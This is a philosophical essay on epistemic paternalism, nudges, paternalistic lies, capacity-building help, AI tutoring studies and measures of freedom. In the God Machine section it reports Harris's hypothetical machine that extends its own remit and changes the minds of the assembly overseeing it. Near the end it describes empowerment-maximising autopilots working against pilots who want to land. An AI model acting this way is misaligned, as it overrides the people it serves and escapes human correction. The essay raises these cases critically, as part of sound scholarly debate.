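Judges keep hearsay and a defendant's earlier convictions from jurors, because jurors who know about them are less likely to judge the facts accurately. According to *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman coined the term "epistemic paternalism" for cases in which whoever controls a communication substitutes their own judgment for the audience's to improve what the audience believes. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock sets out a later definition, under which the guide interferes with a person's freedom to inquire as she sees fit, without consulting her, and aims to leave her with more true beliefs or a better understanding.

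Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, defends the practice with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People are prone to biases that advice and reasoning aids could reduce.
2. They also overrate their own reasoning, so they see why other people need such help but not why they need it themselves.
3. So they will tend not to take the help if it is left up to them.
4. So others are sometimes justified in interfering with their inquiries.

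The second premise also applies to the people who would interfere, who probably overrate their own reasoning too. The jury is also an unusual case because, as Bullock points out, the main reason for keeping evidence from jurors may be to do justice, which benefits society as a whole.

Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, accepts epistemic paternalism for juries but doubts that it should spread. He imagines that you overhear a woman in a library who wants to read about the Vietnam War. You know the subject well, so you hide the least reliable book in your bag until she has gone. This may have helped her, but people's interests change as they read, and she might have moved on to war photography or the battles her father fought in. The bad book might have been a good way into one of those subjects. Unlike a juror's question, hers is not fixed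 in advance, and you cannot keep track of it without talking to her. If you do that, you are helping with her inquiry and no longer interfering with it.

A guide that knew the woman very well might predict where her curiosity would lead. But her curiosity depends partly on what she reads, so a guide that chooses her books also chooses some of her later questions, and could then take credit for answering them.

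*Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (Joshi, 2025) raises a related problem. People use the same evidence to think about many things, so controlling it in one area can distort their reasoning in another. Suppose Fatima's guide hides every story about a health scare that came to nothing. She may judge the risk to her ears more accurately, but she will probably be too frightened by the next scare. Joshi concludes that the guide would need an exceptionally strong grasp of the evidence, which people can rarely achieve.

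### Nudges and how much people can see of them

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as any part of the "choice architecture" that predictably changes what people do "without forbidding any options or significantly changing" their financial incentives. Choice architecture is the way options are presented. A cafeteria manager can nudge students by putting fruit at eye level, and an employer can nudge staff by enrolling them in a pension scheme they're free to leave. Sunstein also counts reminders, warnings and satellite navigation as nudges. Dworkin doubts that all of this is paternalism, since a warning on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy, and he thinks "benevolence" would be an equally good word for it.

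Dworkin grades nudges by how transparent they are to the person being nudged. Fatima's earplugs are a narrowly transparent nudge if she can see them in her basket when she buys a ticket. They are broadly transparent if it is also obvious that someone put them there on purpose, and why. They would be very broadly transparent if the ticket site also explained how the nudge works, for example by adding that most buyers keep whatever is already in the basket. Some nudges are not even narrowly transparent. In one experiment, office workers paid for their coffee more often after a painting of eyes was hung above the machine. Most of those questioned had not noticed the painting or had not connected it with paying.

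One objection to nudges is that hidden influence undermines autonomy. Dworkin thinks this is too strong a claim to make about every hidden nudge. A more limited claim is that a nudge limits someone's autonomy if, once she knew about it, she would reject its influence and it would stop working on her. But in a 2014 study of decisions about end-of-life care, a default had just as much effect when people were told that it had been chosen because defaults usually work. That is only one study of one kind of nudge, but if the result holds more widely, a guide can be open about its nudges without losing much of their effect.

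Sunstein asks officials to disclose the nudges they use. Dworkin points out that a government could meet this condition by announcing that it would put subliminal health messages in television programmes. Viewers would know about the policy but still could not notice a message while it was influencing them. Sunstein accepts that the announcement would satisfy his condition, but thinks the messages might still be objectionable as manipulation.

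Secrecy also makes the power to nudge harder to control. Schmidt, in *The Power to Nudge*, discusses the objection that nudging gives a government "alien control" over citizens, a power over their lives that they do not control. Citizens notice a new tax or a ban and can campaign against it, but critics argue that nudges are harder to notice and so harder to keep in check. This objection is close to the republican complaint about domination.

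Another objection is that nudges exploit bad reasoning. Automatic enrolment works because people tend to stick with what they already have, even when a better option is easy to get. Patients are also more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% of patients survive it than if told that 10% die. Dworkin compares using such tendencies to paying children to read, which gets them to do the right thing for the wrong reason. He thinks it is good for people to act on the reasons they have, but that the benefits of a nudge can matter more if the alternatives are much less effective or much more expensive.

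Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, replies that people can reason well when nudged, because many of the rules of thumb that nudges rely on are good ones. Keeping the default pension fund is sensible if whoever chose it probably knows more about pensions than you do. But Parmer thinks this creates a different danger, because a designer can use people's good reasoning to serve the designer's own ends. For example, an employer whose staff trust the default could choose a fund that pays the employer a commission.

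It is unclear what critics add when they call nudges manipulative, as they often do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports that medical ethicists widely agree that manipulation invalidates consent, but agree much less about which influences, particularly nudges, are manipulative. Dworkin describes experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum in which people on the left usually supported nudges illustrated with liberal policies and opposed those illustrated with conservative ones, while people on the right did the reverse. People may call a nudge manipulative because they already dislike its purpose, so it is more useful to ask what a particular nudge hides or exploits.

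Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* argues that if welfare is what matters, the norm against manipulation is only a rule of thumb, and following it can lead to serious errors when the manipulator is well informed and cares about the chooser. Fatima's guide meets both conditions, but she may be unable to check this, and a less benevolent guide would also claim to meet them.

Defenders of nudges reply to all these objections that some choice architecture is unavoidable. The cafeteria has to put its food somewhere, and an AI assistant that answers a question has to mention something first. Dworkin asks whether students would choose more autonomously if the manager had arrived at the same layout by chance. It is hard to see why they would, and a manager who knows that fruit sells better at eye level can't forget this when she arranges the food. But this reply only covers unavoidable influences,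 and an office can avoid hanging a painting of eyes above its coffee machine. Even where some layout is unavoidable, the manager can explain why she chose this one.

### Lies for someone's own good

For Dworkin, a lie is an assertion that the speaker does not believe, made so that the listener will believe it or at least think that the speaker does. People can also deceive without lying. For example, a husband who worries that his wife will harm herself might replace his sleeping pills with cough medicine and say nothing.

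Dworkin argues that the damage a lie does to someone's autonomy depends on what the lie is about. If a guide persuades a person that politeness mostly causes misery, it interferes with her thinking about how to live. If it lies to her about which medicine works, she keeps her aims but becomes less likely to achieve them. Some paternalistic lies are not meant to change a choice. A doctor who tells a dying patient that he isn't dying may only want to keep him from becoming depressed.

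Epistemic paternalists want to interfere with people so that they believe more truths, and Bullock asks why true beliefs are valuable enough to justify this. If they are valuable because they improve people's lives, a guide should sometimes spread false beliefs, because false beliefs can improve lives too. A patient may feel better after taking a sugar pill that she thinks is a drug, and people with an inflated opinion of themselves may be less prone to depression. American officials have exaggerated the dangers of drugs, suggesting that marijuana creates "crazed killers" and that crack is instantly addictive. Bullock notes that such lies may do more harm than good. But if they did improve people's lives, someone who values truth only for its contribution to well-being could not object to the lies for being false. True beliefs might instead be valuable in themselves, but Bullock finds it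 implausible that this could ever justify interfering with a competent person.

Dworkin thinks lying is always pro tanto wrong because it abuses assertion, which exists to give people evidence of what the speaker takes to be true. A large enough benefit could outweigh this wrong. But lying does more harm when people can't check what the guide tells them, because they have only its word to rely on. If Fatima discovers that her guide lied to her about one concert, she has less reason to believe it about the next, even when it is telling the truth.

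Many Kantians forbid lying and force whatever the benefits. They forbid them even to stop people from harming others, so they certainly forbid them for a person's own good. Dworkin points out that one can allow these methods to protect others and still forbid them for a person's own good. On that view, a guide may use harsher methods to protect other people than to protect the person it is correcting.

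### The God Machine

The bioethicists Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson took this thought to an extreme in *Moral enhancement, freedom and the God Machine* (2012). They imagine a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. If someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It does not interfere with petty theft or tax evasion. Persson and Savulescu explain in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) that interfering with freedom is bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it.

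The God Machine corrects people in order to protect others. What Dworkin calls pure paternalism restricts only the people it protects. Impure paternalism also restricts other people, as when a government stops companies from making cigarettes in order to protect smokers who have accepted the risk. A murder victim has not accepted the risk of being killed, so preventing murder is ordinary protection from harm by others, which Mill allows. The God Machine would be paternalistic only if it blocked murders for the sake of the would-be murderers, perhaps to keep their characters from getting worse.

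The usual objections to paternalism therefore do not apply to the machine, but John Harris, another bioethicist, still finds it "horrific" because of what it does to freedom. He had already defended the freedom to do wrong against proposals to improve people's morals by biomedical means in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), which starts from a line in *Paradise Lost* where God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that nobody can choose the good without the freedom to fall, and that there is no virtue in doing what you must. He would rather improve people's behaviour through upbringing, education and better reasoning. Racial prejudice, for example, usually rests on false beliefs, which other people can argue against.

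Persson and Savulescu reply with a case based on the work of Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a mechanism in your brain would stop you from deciding to do wrong, but it never operates because you decide to do right for good reasons of your own. You seem to deserve as much praise as anyone else. Similarly, someone who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked still stays there freely.

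In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) answers that people can lose a freedom without noticing. If a government secretly cancels your passport, you are no longer free to travel, even if you never try to. Many seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to. If the machine replaced the tablets with sugar pills, these people would lose that option even if they died without trying to use the pills.

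Persson and Savulescu are right that the person in the locked room deserves credit for her decision, though, as Harris says, she has fewer options than she thinks. Persson and Savulescu's defence also covers only people whose decisions the machine never changes. When the machine does intervene, it changes a person's mind without giving him a reason, so only protecting the victims could justify it.

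That case is strong. Persson and Savulescu quote Ivan Karamazov, who asks why a child should suffer so that people can know good and evil. Nothing a torturer might learn from torturing a child is worth what happens to the child. But protecting victims doesn't require secrecy. A machine that froze an attacker's arm would save the victim just as well, and the attacker would know what had happened and could still think about it for himself.

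Persson and Savulescu admit that the machine goes further than the law, because people can break laws but could not do what the machine prevents. If the list of forbidden acts were wrong, nobody could disobey it. Harris asked in his book *How to be Good* (2016) how anyone would regulate, challenge or review the machine, and Persson and Savulescu reply that an elected assembly could review its work. But they would make parts of the list permanent, and the machine would interfere with any members about to change them. The assembly could then correct only the mistakes that the designers had allowed for. In his later response to them, Harris adds that a machine able to think for itself might extend its own remit, for instance by deciding that sight leads people into temptation and having all future children born blind. An assembly could hardly stop this, because the machine can also change the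 members' minds.

### Looking for the least restrictive means

The principle of the least restrictive means, from public health ethics, seems to rank the methods a guide might use. Under this principle, an intervention should restrict people's freedom no more than its goal requires. *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means* (Byskov, 2019) describes an influential version, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' "intervention ladder". The ladder rises from doing nothing or simply monitoring the situation, through giving information, enabling choice, changing the default, offering incentives, imposing disincentives such as fines, and restricting choice, to eliminating choice. Interventions higher on the ladder need stronger justification.

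The ladder has no rung for lying or hiding evidence. If only the number of remaining options mattered, both could rank below a small fine, since Fatima can still go to the concert after her guide lies to her. Ranking them higher requires counting the damage to her reasoning as well, and the principle doesn't determine how much of that damage equals the loss of an option.

Counting options is also a poor way to measure freedom. Byskov argues that the freedom to care for one's children matters more than the freedom to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid. Isolation during an epidemic restricts a disabled person who depends on relatives for care more than it restricts someone who can look after herself. Some interventions higher up the ladder even increase freedom, such as a subsidy that lets poorer people afford a vaccine. Byskov therefore proposes asking whether an intervention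 restricts valuable freedoms.

This is an improvement, but someone then has to decide which freedoms are valuable. Byskov suggests that buying sugary drinks in public institutions may not be a valuable choice in itself. Fatima's guide could say the same about loud concerts and conclude that hiding the keys hardly restricts her. But if the guide goes by her values, hiding the keys is a serious restriction.

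Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, argue that a general duty to infringe as little as possible divides into separate duties about liberty, privacy, justice and so on. They imagine a 20% tax on large sugary drinks that applies only in the poorest areas and prevents as much obesity as a nationwide ban. The tax leaves people more options, but it burdens those who are already worst off, so the ban may be the lesser infringement overall.

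*Radically questioning the principle of the least restrictive alternative* (Saghai 2014) discusses Nir Eyal's example of hospitals that need patients for trainee doctors to treat. A hospital could assign trainees by default and let patients ask for someone fully trained, knowing that many would be too embarrassed to ask. Or it could hold a lottery and make anyone who refused the result go elsewhere. The default leaves patients freer, but Eyal prefers the lottery because it does not rely on shame. Saghai replies that most supporters of the principle apply it only when two policies are equal in every other morally relevant respect. That avoids Eyal's objection, but policies are almost never equal, so the principle rarely applies. Saghai would limit it to fundamental liberties, such as freedom of movement, which is how American constitutional law originally used it.

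The principle does not give a single ranking of methods, but it can still rule some out. If earplugs would protect Fatima's hearing just as well as staying home, the guide is not justified in hiding the keys. If a default works equally well when explained, the guide should explain it. A God Machine that could stop attackers by freezing their arms should not alter their minds instead.

But suppose Fatima takes the earplugs out because they spoil the music, and nothing short of hiding the keys would work. Allen and Selgelid point out that the condition gives no guidance when the more effective method is also more morally objectionable. The guide would have to decide whether saving her hearing justifies taking the decision away from her, and could not do so by comparing methods.

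## Help meant to build a person's own capacity

Under the capacity-building rule, Fatima's guide would consider what she will be able to do after its help. In one precise version, a guide may intervene in a person's life without her consent only if it has good reason to expect that, once its help ends, she will be better able to direct her own life than if it had not intervened.

Help meant to build a person's capacity should be judged against what she could have done without it, not against what she could do before. A ten-year-old will manage more at twelve whatever her parents do, so her progress alone does not justify their rules. Help can also be justified if it preserves an ability that would otherwise have declined, even if the ability never grows. The person must also have the ability after the help ends. Otherwise a guide could make all her decisions and count the good results as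 an improvement in her judgment.

This rule and a rule of maximising welfare can lead to different decisions. Deafness would probably make Fatima's life worse in several ways, but deaf people direct their own lives, so the guide could not easily defend hiding the keys as protecting her self-direction. An amputation against Ruth's will might meet the rule's condition, since it could save her life. But "only if" makes the condition necessary for any intervention and leaves open whether it is sufficient.

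### Free to give up one's freedom

A guide that treats autonomy as a goal may restrict someone now so that she has more autonomy later, a trade it could not make for her if it treated autonomy as a constraint. Dworkin notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a consequentialist who counts autonomy among the goods to maximise can end up with the goal view. A guide with this view weighs benefits much as a welfare-maximiser does, and differs mainly in what it counts as a benefit.

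The slavery contract that Mill would not enforce is a useful test case. His argument in *On Liberty* runs roughly as follows:

1. Others should leave a person's voluntary choices alone out of consideration for his liberty. His choosing something is also evidence that he finds it desirable, or at least bearable.
2. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up every later use of his liberty.
3. So this one choice defeats the purpose for which others leave him free to choose. Once he is a slave, his staying put is no longer evidence that he finds his position bearable.
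4. So the principle of freedom does not require anyone to honour the contract.

This looks like the goal view, since Mill compares one use of liberty with all the later uses it would rule out. But if a loss of later freedom were enough to justify interference, the state could also ban lifelong religious vows and force adults to attend evening classes that would widen their choices. The argument about slavery, however, only requires the courts to refuse to help the master, so the man may still work for him unpaid for as long as he is willing.

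Someone who treats autonomy as a constraint can reach the same conclusion for a different reason. To enforce the contract, officials would have to drag the man back on the day he tried to leave, overriding a competent adult's decision about his own life. If Sun is right that nobody can give up the power to refuse what others do to their body, the man's earlier signature does not change this.

The two views differ on a shorter contract. Suppose a poor man agrees to work for an employer for five years in return for passage to a richer country and training as an electrician, but wants to leave after one year. If autonomy is a goal, and his new trade would give him forty years of independence, the courts might be right to send him back to the employer. If autonomy is a constraint, they may make him repay the fare but not force him to stay. The views also differ on an adult who cannot read and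 refuses lessons. On the goal view, a guide could lock him in a classroom for six months if that would teach him to read.

The constraint seems right in both cases. Its drawback is that it also protects a competent person's choice to take a drug she knows will destroy her mind, and in that case the goal view is hard to reject. But a guide that could restrict competent adults whenever it expected a later gain in autonomy would have very wide powers, since it could describe almost any restriction as training. The rule is more useful for children and for patients who lack decision-making capacity, whom a guide sometimes has to overrule anyway. For everyone else, it works best as a standard for help that they are free to refuse.

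### How help can make people less capable

Help that people are free to refuse can still leave them worse at managing on their own. Ellerman (2025) argues in *External Assistance to Autonomy* that the more directly effective outside help is, the more it tends to displace what people would have done for themselves. He draws on paradoxes about teaching people to think for themselves, but many of his examples come from aid to poor countries.

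Helpers override people's own motives when they supply both the instructions and the reasons to follow them. Ellerman compares such helpers to someone in a helicopter above a maze, who can see the way out and uses rewards and penalties to push the people below towards it. In his chapter of *Capacity for Development* (2002), edited by Fukuda-Parr, Lopes and Malik, he grants that this sometimes works. If a lender makes its money conditional on abolishing a tax, the government abolishes it and taxpayers gladly comply. But a reform of how courts settle disputes also requires judges and businesses to change their habits. A government that passes the law only to get the loan has little reason to make sure they do, and years later the lender may find that the law has had no effect.

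Help undercuts people when it takes away their reason to try. Aid given to people because they need it also slightly rewards them for continuing to need it. Ellerman compares this to insurance that makes people careless. He quotes a 1952 memo in which Robert Marjolin, the French architect of the Marshall Plan, warned that the constant possibility of American aid was making it harder for Western European governments to put their finances in order. Ellerman does not oppose emergency relief, but thinks relief for people who can help themselves should have a time limit.

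The helper's own interests can make both problems worse. An aid agency that has to spend its budget will tend to believe applicants who pretend to want reform, and applicants will get better at pretending.

Ellerman's alternative is indirect help, which he illustrates with an example from Ashby. A father has ten minutes to teach his child English words. He could explain a few, or show the child how to use a dictionary. If he chooses the dictionary, the child knows no new words after the ten minutes but can look up any number of them without him. For aid agencies, indirect help means looking for projects people already want to carry out and paying only part of the cost, or paying only after they have funded the first stage themselves. It also means training local people to do a job even if they do it badly at first, so long as they have a way to learn from their mistakes.

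Ellerman quotes a test that Mill proposed for this kind of help. Assistance should improve a person's chances of succeeding by his own efforts, without "substituting itself for the person's own labour, skill, and prudence". Lending him tools passes the test, but doing the whole job for him does not. Mill's position on poisons in *On Liberty* also fits the test. He allows the state to require a warning label, which helps buyers use their own prudence, but objects to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase.

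Ellerman's theory is plausible, but he supports it mostly with examples and the testimony of people who have worked in aid or education. Aid can fail for many other reasons, such as war and bad government. He fairly criticizes evaluations of social funds, which give communities grants for things like schools and clinics. These evaluations compare communities that received grants with similar ones that received nothing, and unsurprisingly find better facilities where the money went. Ellerman wants a comparison with communities that had the same resources for the best alternative approach. His own theory needs the same kind of test, in which researchers give similar people direct help, indirect help or none, and later check what they can do alone.

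### Hints, boosts and nudges

Teachers often give support they mean to withdraw, which educators call scaffolding. The teacher does the part of a task that the learner cannot yet do, and hands over more of it as the learner improves. If the teacher keeps doing too much, the learner misses the practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites research on "desirable difficulties", which found that learning often lasts longer when practice feels harder. People learn partly by struggling to remember something or find a mistake.

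A teacher can also withdraw support too soon. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. Students who were told what to change had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who received only questions to reflect on. Feedback that combined the two did better than either kind alone. Students can revise an essay without learning to write, but a beginner who does not know what to do with a question gets little practice from it.

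Behavioural scientists contrast nudges with boosts, which teach a skill or supply a tool for deciding. Suppose a doctor knows that an operation's survival rate persuades more patients than the matching death rate. She can nudge a patient by picking the wording that leads to the better choice. To boost him, she shows him how to convert either figure into the other and suggests that he ask for the same figures about the alternatives. If a salesman later quotes him a carefully chosen percentage, the boost may help him if he remembers it, but the nudge won't.

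A boost needs the person's cooperation. Fatima has to pay attention to learn to use a sound-level meter, whereas she may wear earplugs just because they came with her ticket. This makes boosts easier to reconcile with autonomy as a constraint, but it also means they do little for people who are tired, busy or uninterested. Even the meter helps only while she has it with her, though she decides when to use it.

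People can also set their own defaults. *Self-nudging is more ethical, but less efficient than social nudging* (Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman, 2023) tested this with 1,080 members of the public, who decided over ten days how much to contribute to a common pot. As the title indicates, letting people choose their own default avoided some ethical problems but was less efficient than choosing a cooperative default for them. The experiment involved a shared good, so it does not show how well people would choose defaults to protect their own health or savings.

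### Performance with help and ability afterwards

A researcher must test people without help to find out whether the help builds their ability. Fan writes *Y* for what a person produces with help, and *K*<sub>0</sub> and *K*<sub>1</sub> for what she can do unaided before and after a period of using it. Learning is the difference, Δ*K* = *K*<sub>1</sub> − *K*<sub>0</sub>. A person can have a high *Y* even when her Δ*K* is zero or negative. The capacity-building rule also requires comparing her Δ*K* with what it would have been without the help.

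*'Good Nudge Lullaby'* (de Haan and Linde, 2018) tested for this kind of effect in nudges. According to *Default options can lead to poorer choices* (2017), an account from NHH, the Norwegian business school where de Haan worked, participants repeatedly had to find the best of six options in a difficult task. The default was the best option for one group and random for the other. The group with good defaults almost always accepted them. After 25 rounds, its defaults became random too. Its members soon noticed the change, and many stopped following the defaults, but they still chose worse than the people who had faced random defaults from the start.

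The later rounds measured how people cope when guidance gets worse, which differs slightly from what they can do without guidance. The participants may have been as good at the task as ever but slow to stop trusting a source that had been reliable. This habit is sensible when defaults stay good, but it harms people if an employer or government later sets the defaults carelessly. The experiment used an artificial task in a laboratory, so it is weak evidence about pensions or health care.

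Research on AI tutors provides a more direct test. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic in mathematics, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had a chat interface built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. A third group had a guarded version, which used the same model but was also given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers.

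An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average scores of the classes without AI and the estimated effect of each tutor. Together they imply these scores out of 100:

| Help during practice | Practice score (with help) | Exam score (without help) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chat interface | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

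The ordinary interface raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores, and its exam scores did not differ significantly from those of the classes without AI. The guardrails seem to have prevented most of the harm, but the guarded tutor did not measurably build ability. Both tutors would have looked very successful from the practice scores alone.

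Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the ordinary interface as a crutch. The most common message was a request for the answer. Unlike the ordinary interface, the guarded tutor had the correct solutions as well as instructions to withhold them. The ordinary interface gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it, so its mistakes could also have misled pupils, although the researchers' analysis suggested that these mistakes were not the main cause. The exam came straight after the practice, so the results do not show what pupils remembered months later.

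Adults learning at work may face the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers learning to use an unfamiliar software library. According to an account published by the AI company Anthropic, 52 mostly junior engineers took part. They had 35 minutes for two coding tasks, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

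How the engineers used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. Four who left all the coding to it finished fastest and averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves ran into many errors but averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and because the engineers chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were keener to learn. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it is weak evidence of how good any of them will be in a year.

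A designer could try to make people do more of the work. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) asked 24 people to write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with no AI, and with six chatbots that were deliberately awkward to use. The first of the six required a prompt of at least 20 words and gave a reply about half as long as the prompt. The second required users to draft an answer before it replied. The third showed its text only while users held down four keys, and the fourth showed its text for only 15 seconds at a time. The fifth gave one sentence per turn, and the sixth replied only with questions.

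All six increased the participants' workload, their time on the task and their feeling that the writing was their own, but these measures only cover working with help. Later in the session, after an interview and 50 arithmetic problems, the participants tried to recall what they had written. They averaged 0.38 out of 1 for text written with the ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 with the one that asked questions, and 0.88 for text written alone. Asking users for a draft first did not significantly improve recall, perhaps because the chatbot then gave them a fairly complete text to adopt.

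Remembering a paragraph is some evidence of having thought about it, but Chen and Gero did not test whether anyone became a better writer. On average, people took longer with every awkward chatbot than when writing alone, and none of the chatbots led to better recall. Some people worked around the obstacles. One participant spent effort meeting the 20-word minimum with long strings of repeated letters and learned nothing from it.

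Other trials have found that AI can improve how well people perform without it. Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted a week, and it was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. In trials by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants in total, however, assistance lowered unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation.

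These results fit Mill's test well, because help did the most harm where it replaced people's own work. But Fan points out that no trial she reviews randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did. Researchers assigned the kind of tool, or access to it, and people then used it as they liked. A tool that only gives hints does not guarantee learning. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found that practice aimed at three correct answers in a row helped more learners reach that goal but did not by itself improve their scores on a delayed test. The most encouraging delayed results came from building AI into that practice, but these were only marginally significant.

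### Skills a person can leave to others

Mill's test is too strict to apply to all help. It would rule out dentistry, because dentists substitute their own labour and skill for their patients', yet people who can't fill their own teeth are no less in charge of their lives. The experiments on AI tested people's mathematics, programming and memory of a paragraph, and someone can lose a skill like these without getting worse at deciding how to live.

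A skill matters more to self-direction when a person needs it to judge the help she gets. Pupils who could not solve a problem themselves had little chance of knowing whether the ordinary tutor's answer was among the 51% that were right. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the engineers who used AI fell furthest behind those who had none at finding errors, the skill they would need to check an assistant's code. People may also need a skill when help fails. Bastani and colleagues mention that American aviation regulators have advised pilots to minimise their use of autopilot so that they can still fly when it malfunctions.

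People may not notice that they are losing a skill. The pupils who used the ordinary interface did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. A guide therefore cannot rely on people's own impressions of whether its help is building their ability, and has to see what they can do without that help.

That does not entitle the guide to choose which skills a competent adult should keep. Many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted to switch between being questioned and getting direct help, depending on the task. A woman who wants to speak French may ask her guide to make her try each sentence first, but to fill in her tax return without teaching her anything. Making her try first is hardly paternalism if she has agreed to it and can switch it off.

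## Measuring how much a person can choose

A guide that is not allowed to decide which skills a competent adult should keep could try to avoid such decisions altogether by giving people more options and letting them choose. Fatima's guide would then need no opinion about whether concerts matter more than hearing, but it would need a way to tell which of two situations gives her more choice. Both economists and AI researchers have tried to provide one.

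### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for deciding which of two sets of options offers more freedom. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, states them roughly as follows:

1. Any two sets that contain a single option offer equal freedom, whatever the options are.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
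3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing an option that both contain, does not change which set offers more freedom.

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms ranks sets by the number of options in them. Suppose one person can walk or take the bus, and another can take a train or a taxi. By the first axiom, being able only to walk offers as much freedom as being able only to take the train. Adding the bus to both gives {walk, bus} and {train, bus}, which are equal by the third axiom. The bus alone also equals the taxi alone, so adding the train to both makes {train, bus} equal to {train, taxi}. The two people are therefore equally free. The same steps work for any two sets of the same size, and the second axiom puts larger sets above smaller ones.

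Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this counting principle "naive". *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) describes their example of someone who can already travel in a blue car and gains the option of a red one. If we only count options, the red car adds as much freedom as a new railway line would. Pattanaik and Xu later added a measure of how similar the options are, but the theory doesn't supply that measure, so someone has to choose it. Most travellers would consider the two cars the same option, but a couple hiring one for their wedding might care about the colour.

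Foster shows that the trouble comes mainly from the first axiom. Even with the other two weakened to versions that almost nobody would dispute, the only rankings left are those that count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. With a ceiling of one, all sets offer equal freedom. So a measure that ignores what the options are can do little more than count them.

The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that the value of the options matters too. A prisoner who can choose among three cells has as many options as a student who can choose among three universities, but it would be odd to call them equally free. In Foster's summary, Sen defines capabilities as people's real freedoms to achieve "beings and doings they value and have reason to value".

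Judging a set of options only by its best one is the opposite mistake. Sen points out in *Freedom of Choice* (1987) that standard economics does this when it values what a consumer can afford only by what she buys. By that measure, she would be no worse off if everything except her favourite disappeared. Sen replies that she would have lost some freedom even if her interests did not suffer, and that how much freedom she has is a separate question from how much good it does her. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. If society closed every other occupation to her, she could still become an engineer, but she would hardly have chosen it in the same sense.

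One compromise seems well suited to a modest guide. Jill may not yet know whether she will prefer engineering or teaching, so the guide could say that one set of options offers her at least as much freedom as another if it would serve her at least as well under every preference she might turn out to have. Someone then has to list those preferences. If the list has only one entry, the guide is again comparing sets by their best option. Foster notes that a version of this approach due to Kenneth Arrow can reduce to counting options again if the list includes every logically possible preference and treats them all as equally likely. Excluding any preference, even a preference for prison cells, requires a judgment about what people might want, though in that case a very safe one.

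### Empowerment and the pilot who wants to land

AI researchers came to the problem from information theory. They wanted machines that could help people without first working out what those people were after. Their main measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, define it as the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions *A* and the state of the world *S* some steps later:

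empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*), where *I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

*H*(*S*) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer learns what the person did. The maximum is over all the probabilities she could assign to the available actions. Suppose she stands in a hall with four doors to four different rooms. If she picks a door at random, an observer has two bits of uncertainty about where she will end up, and none after seeing which door she took, so her empowerment is two bits. If all four doors open onto the same courtyard, her empowerment is zero.

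Because the maximum is hard to compute, many researchers instead use "effective empowerment", the mutual information under the person's actual pattern of behaviour. This changes the meaning of the measure. A woman who always takes the left-hand door has an effective empowerment of zero, because an observer learns nothing from her choice, even though she could have taken any other door.

Both versions value having options but not using them. A pilot can reach many more places from the air than after landing, so a helper that only preserves options has a reason to keep the aircraft up. Researchers have seen this in systems where an autopilot shares control with a human pilot. When the autopilot gives too much weight to empowerment, it keeps hovering and works against the pilot's attempts to land. Researchers usually fix this by also giving the autopilot a goal, but someone then has to choose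 how much weight options get relative to that goal.

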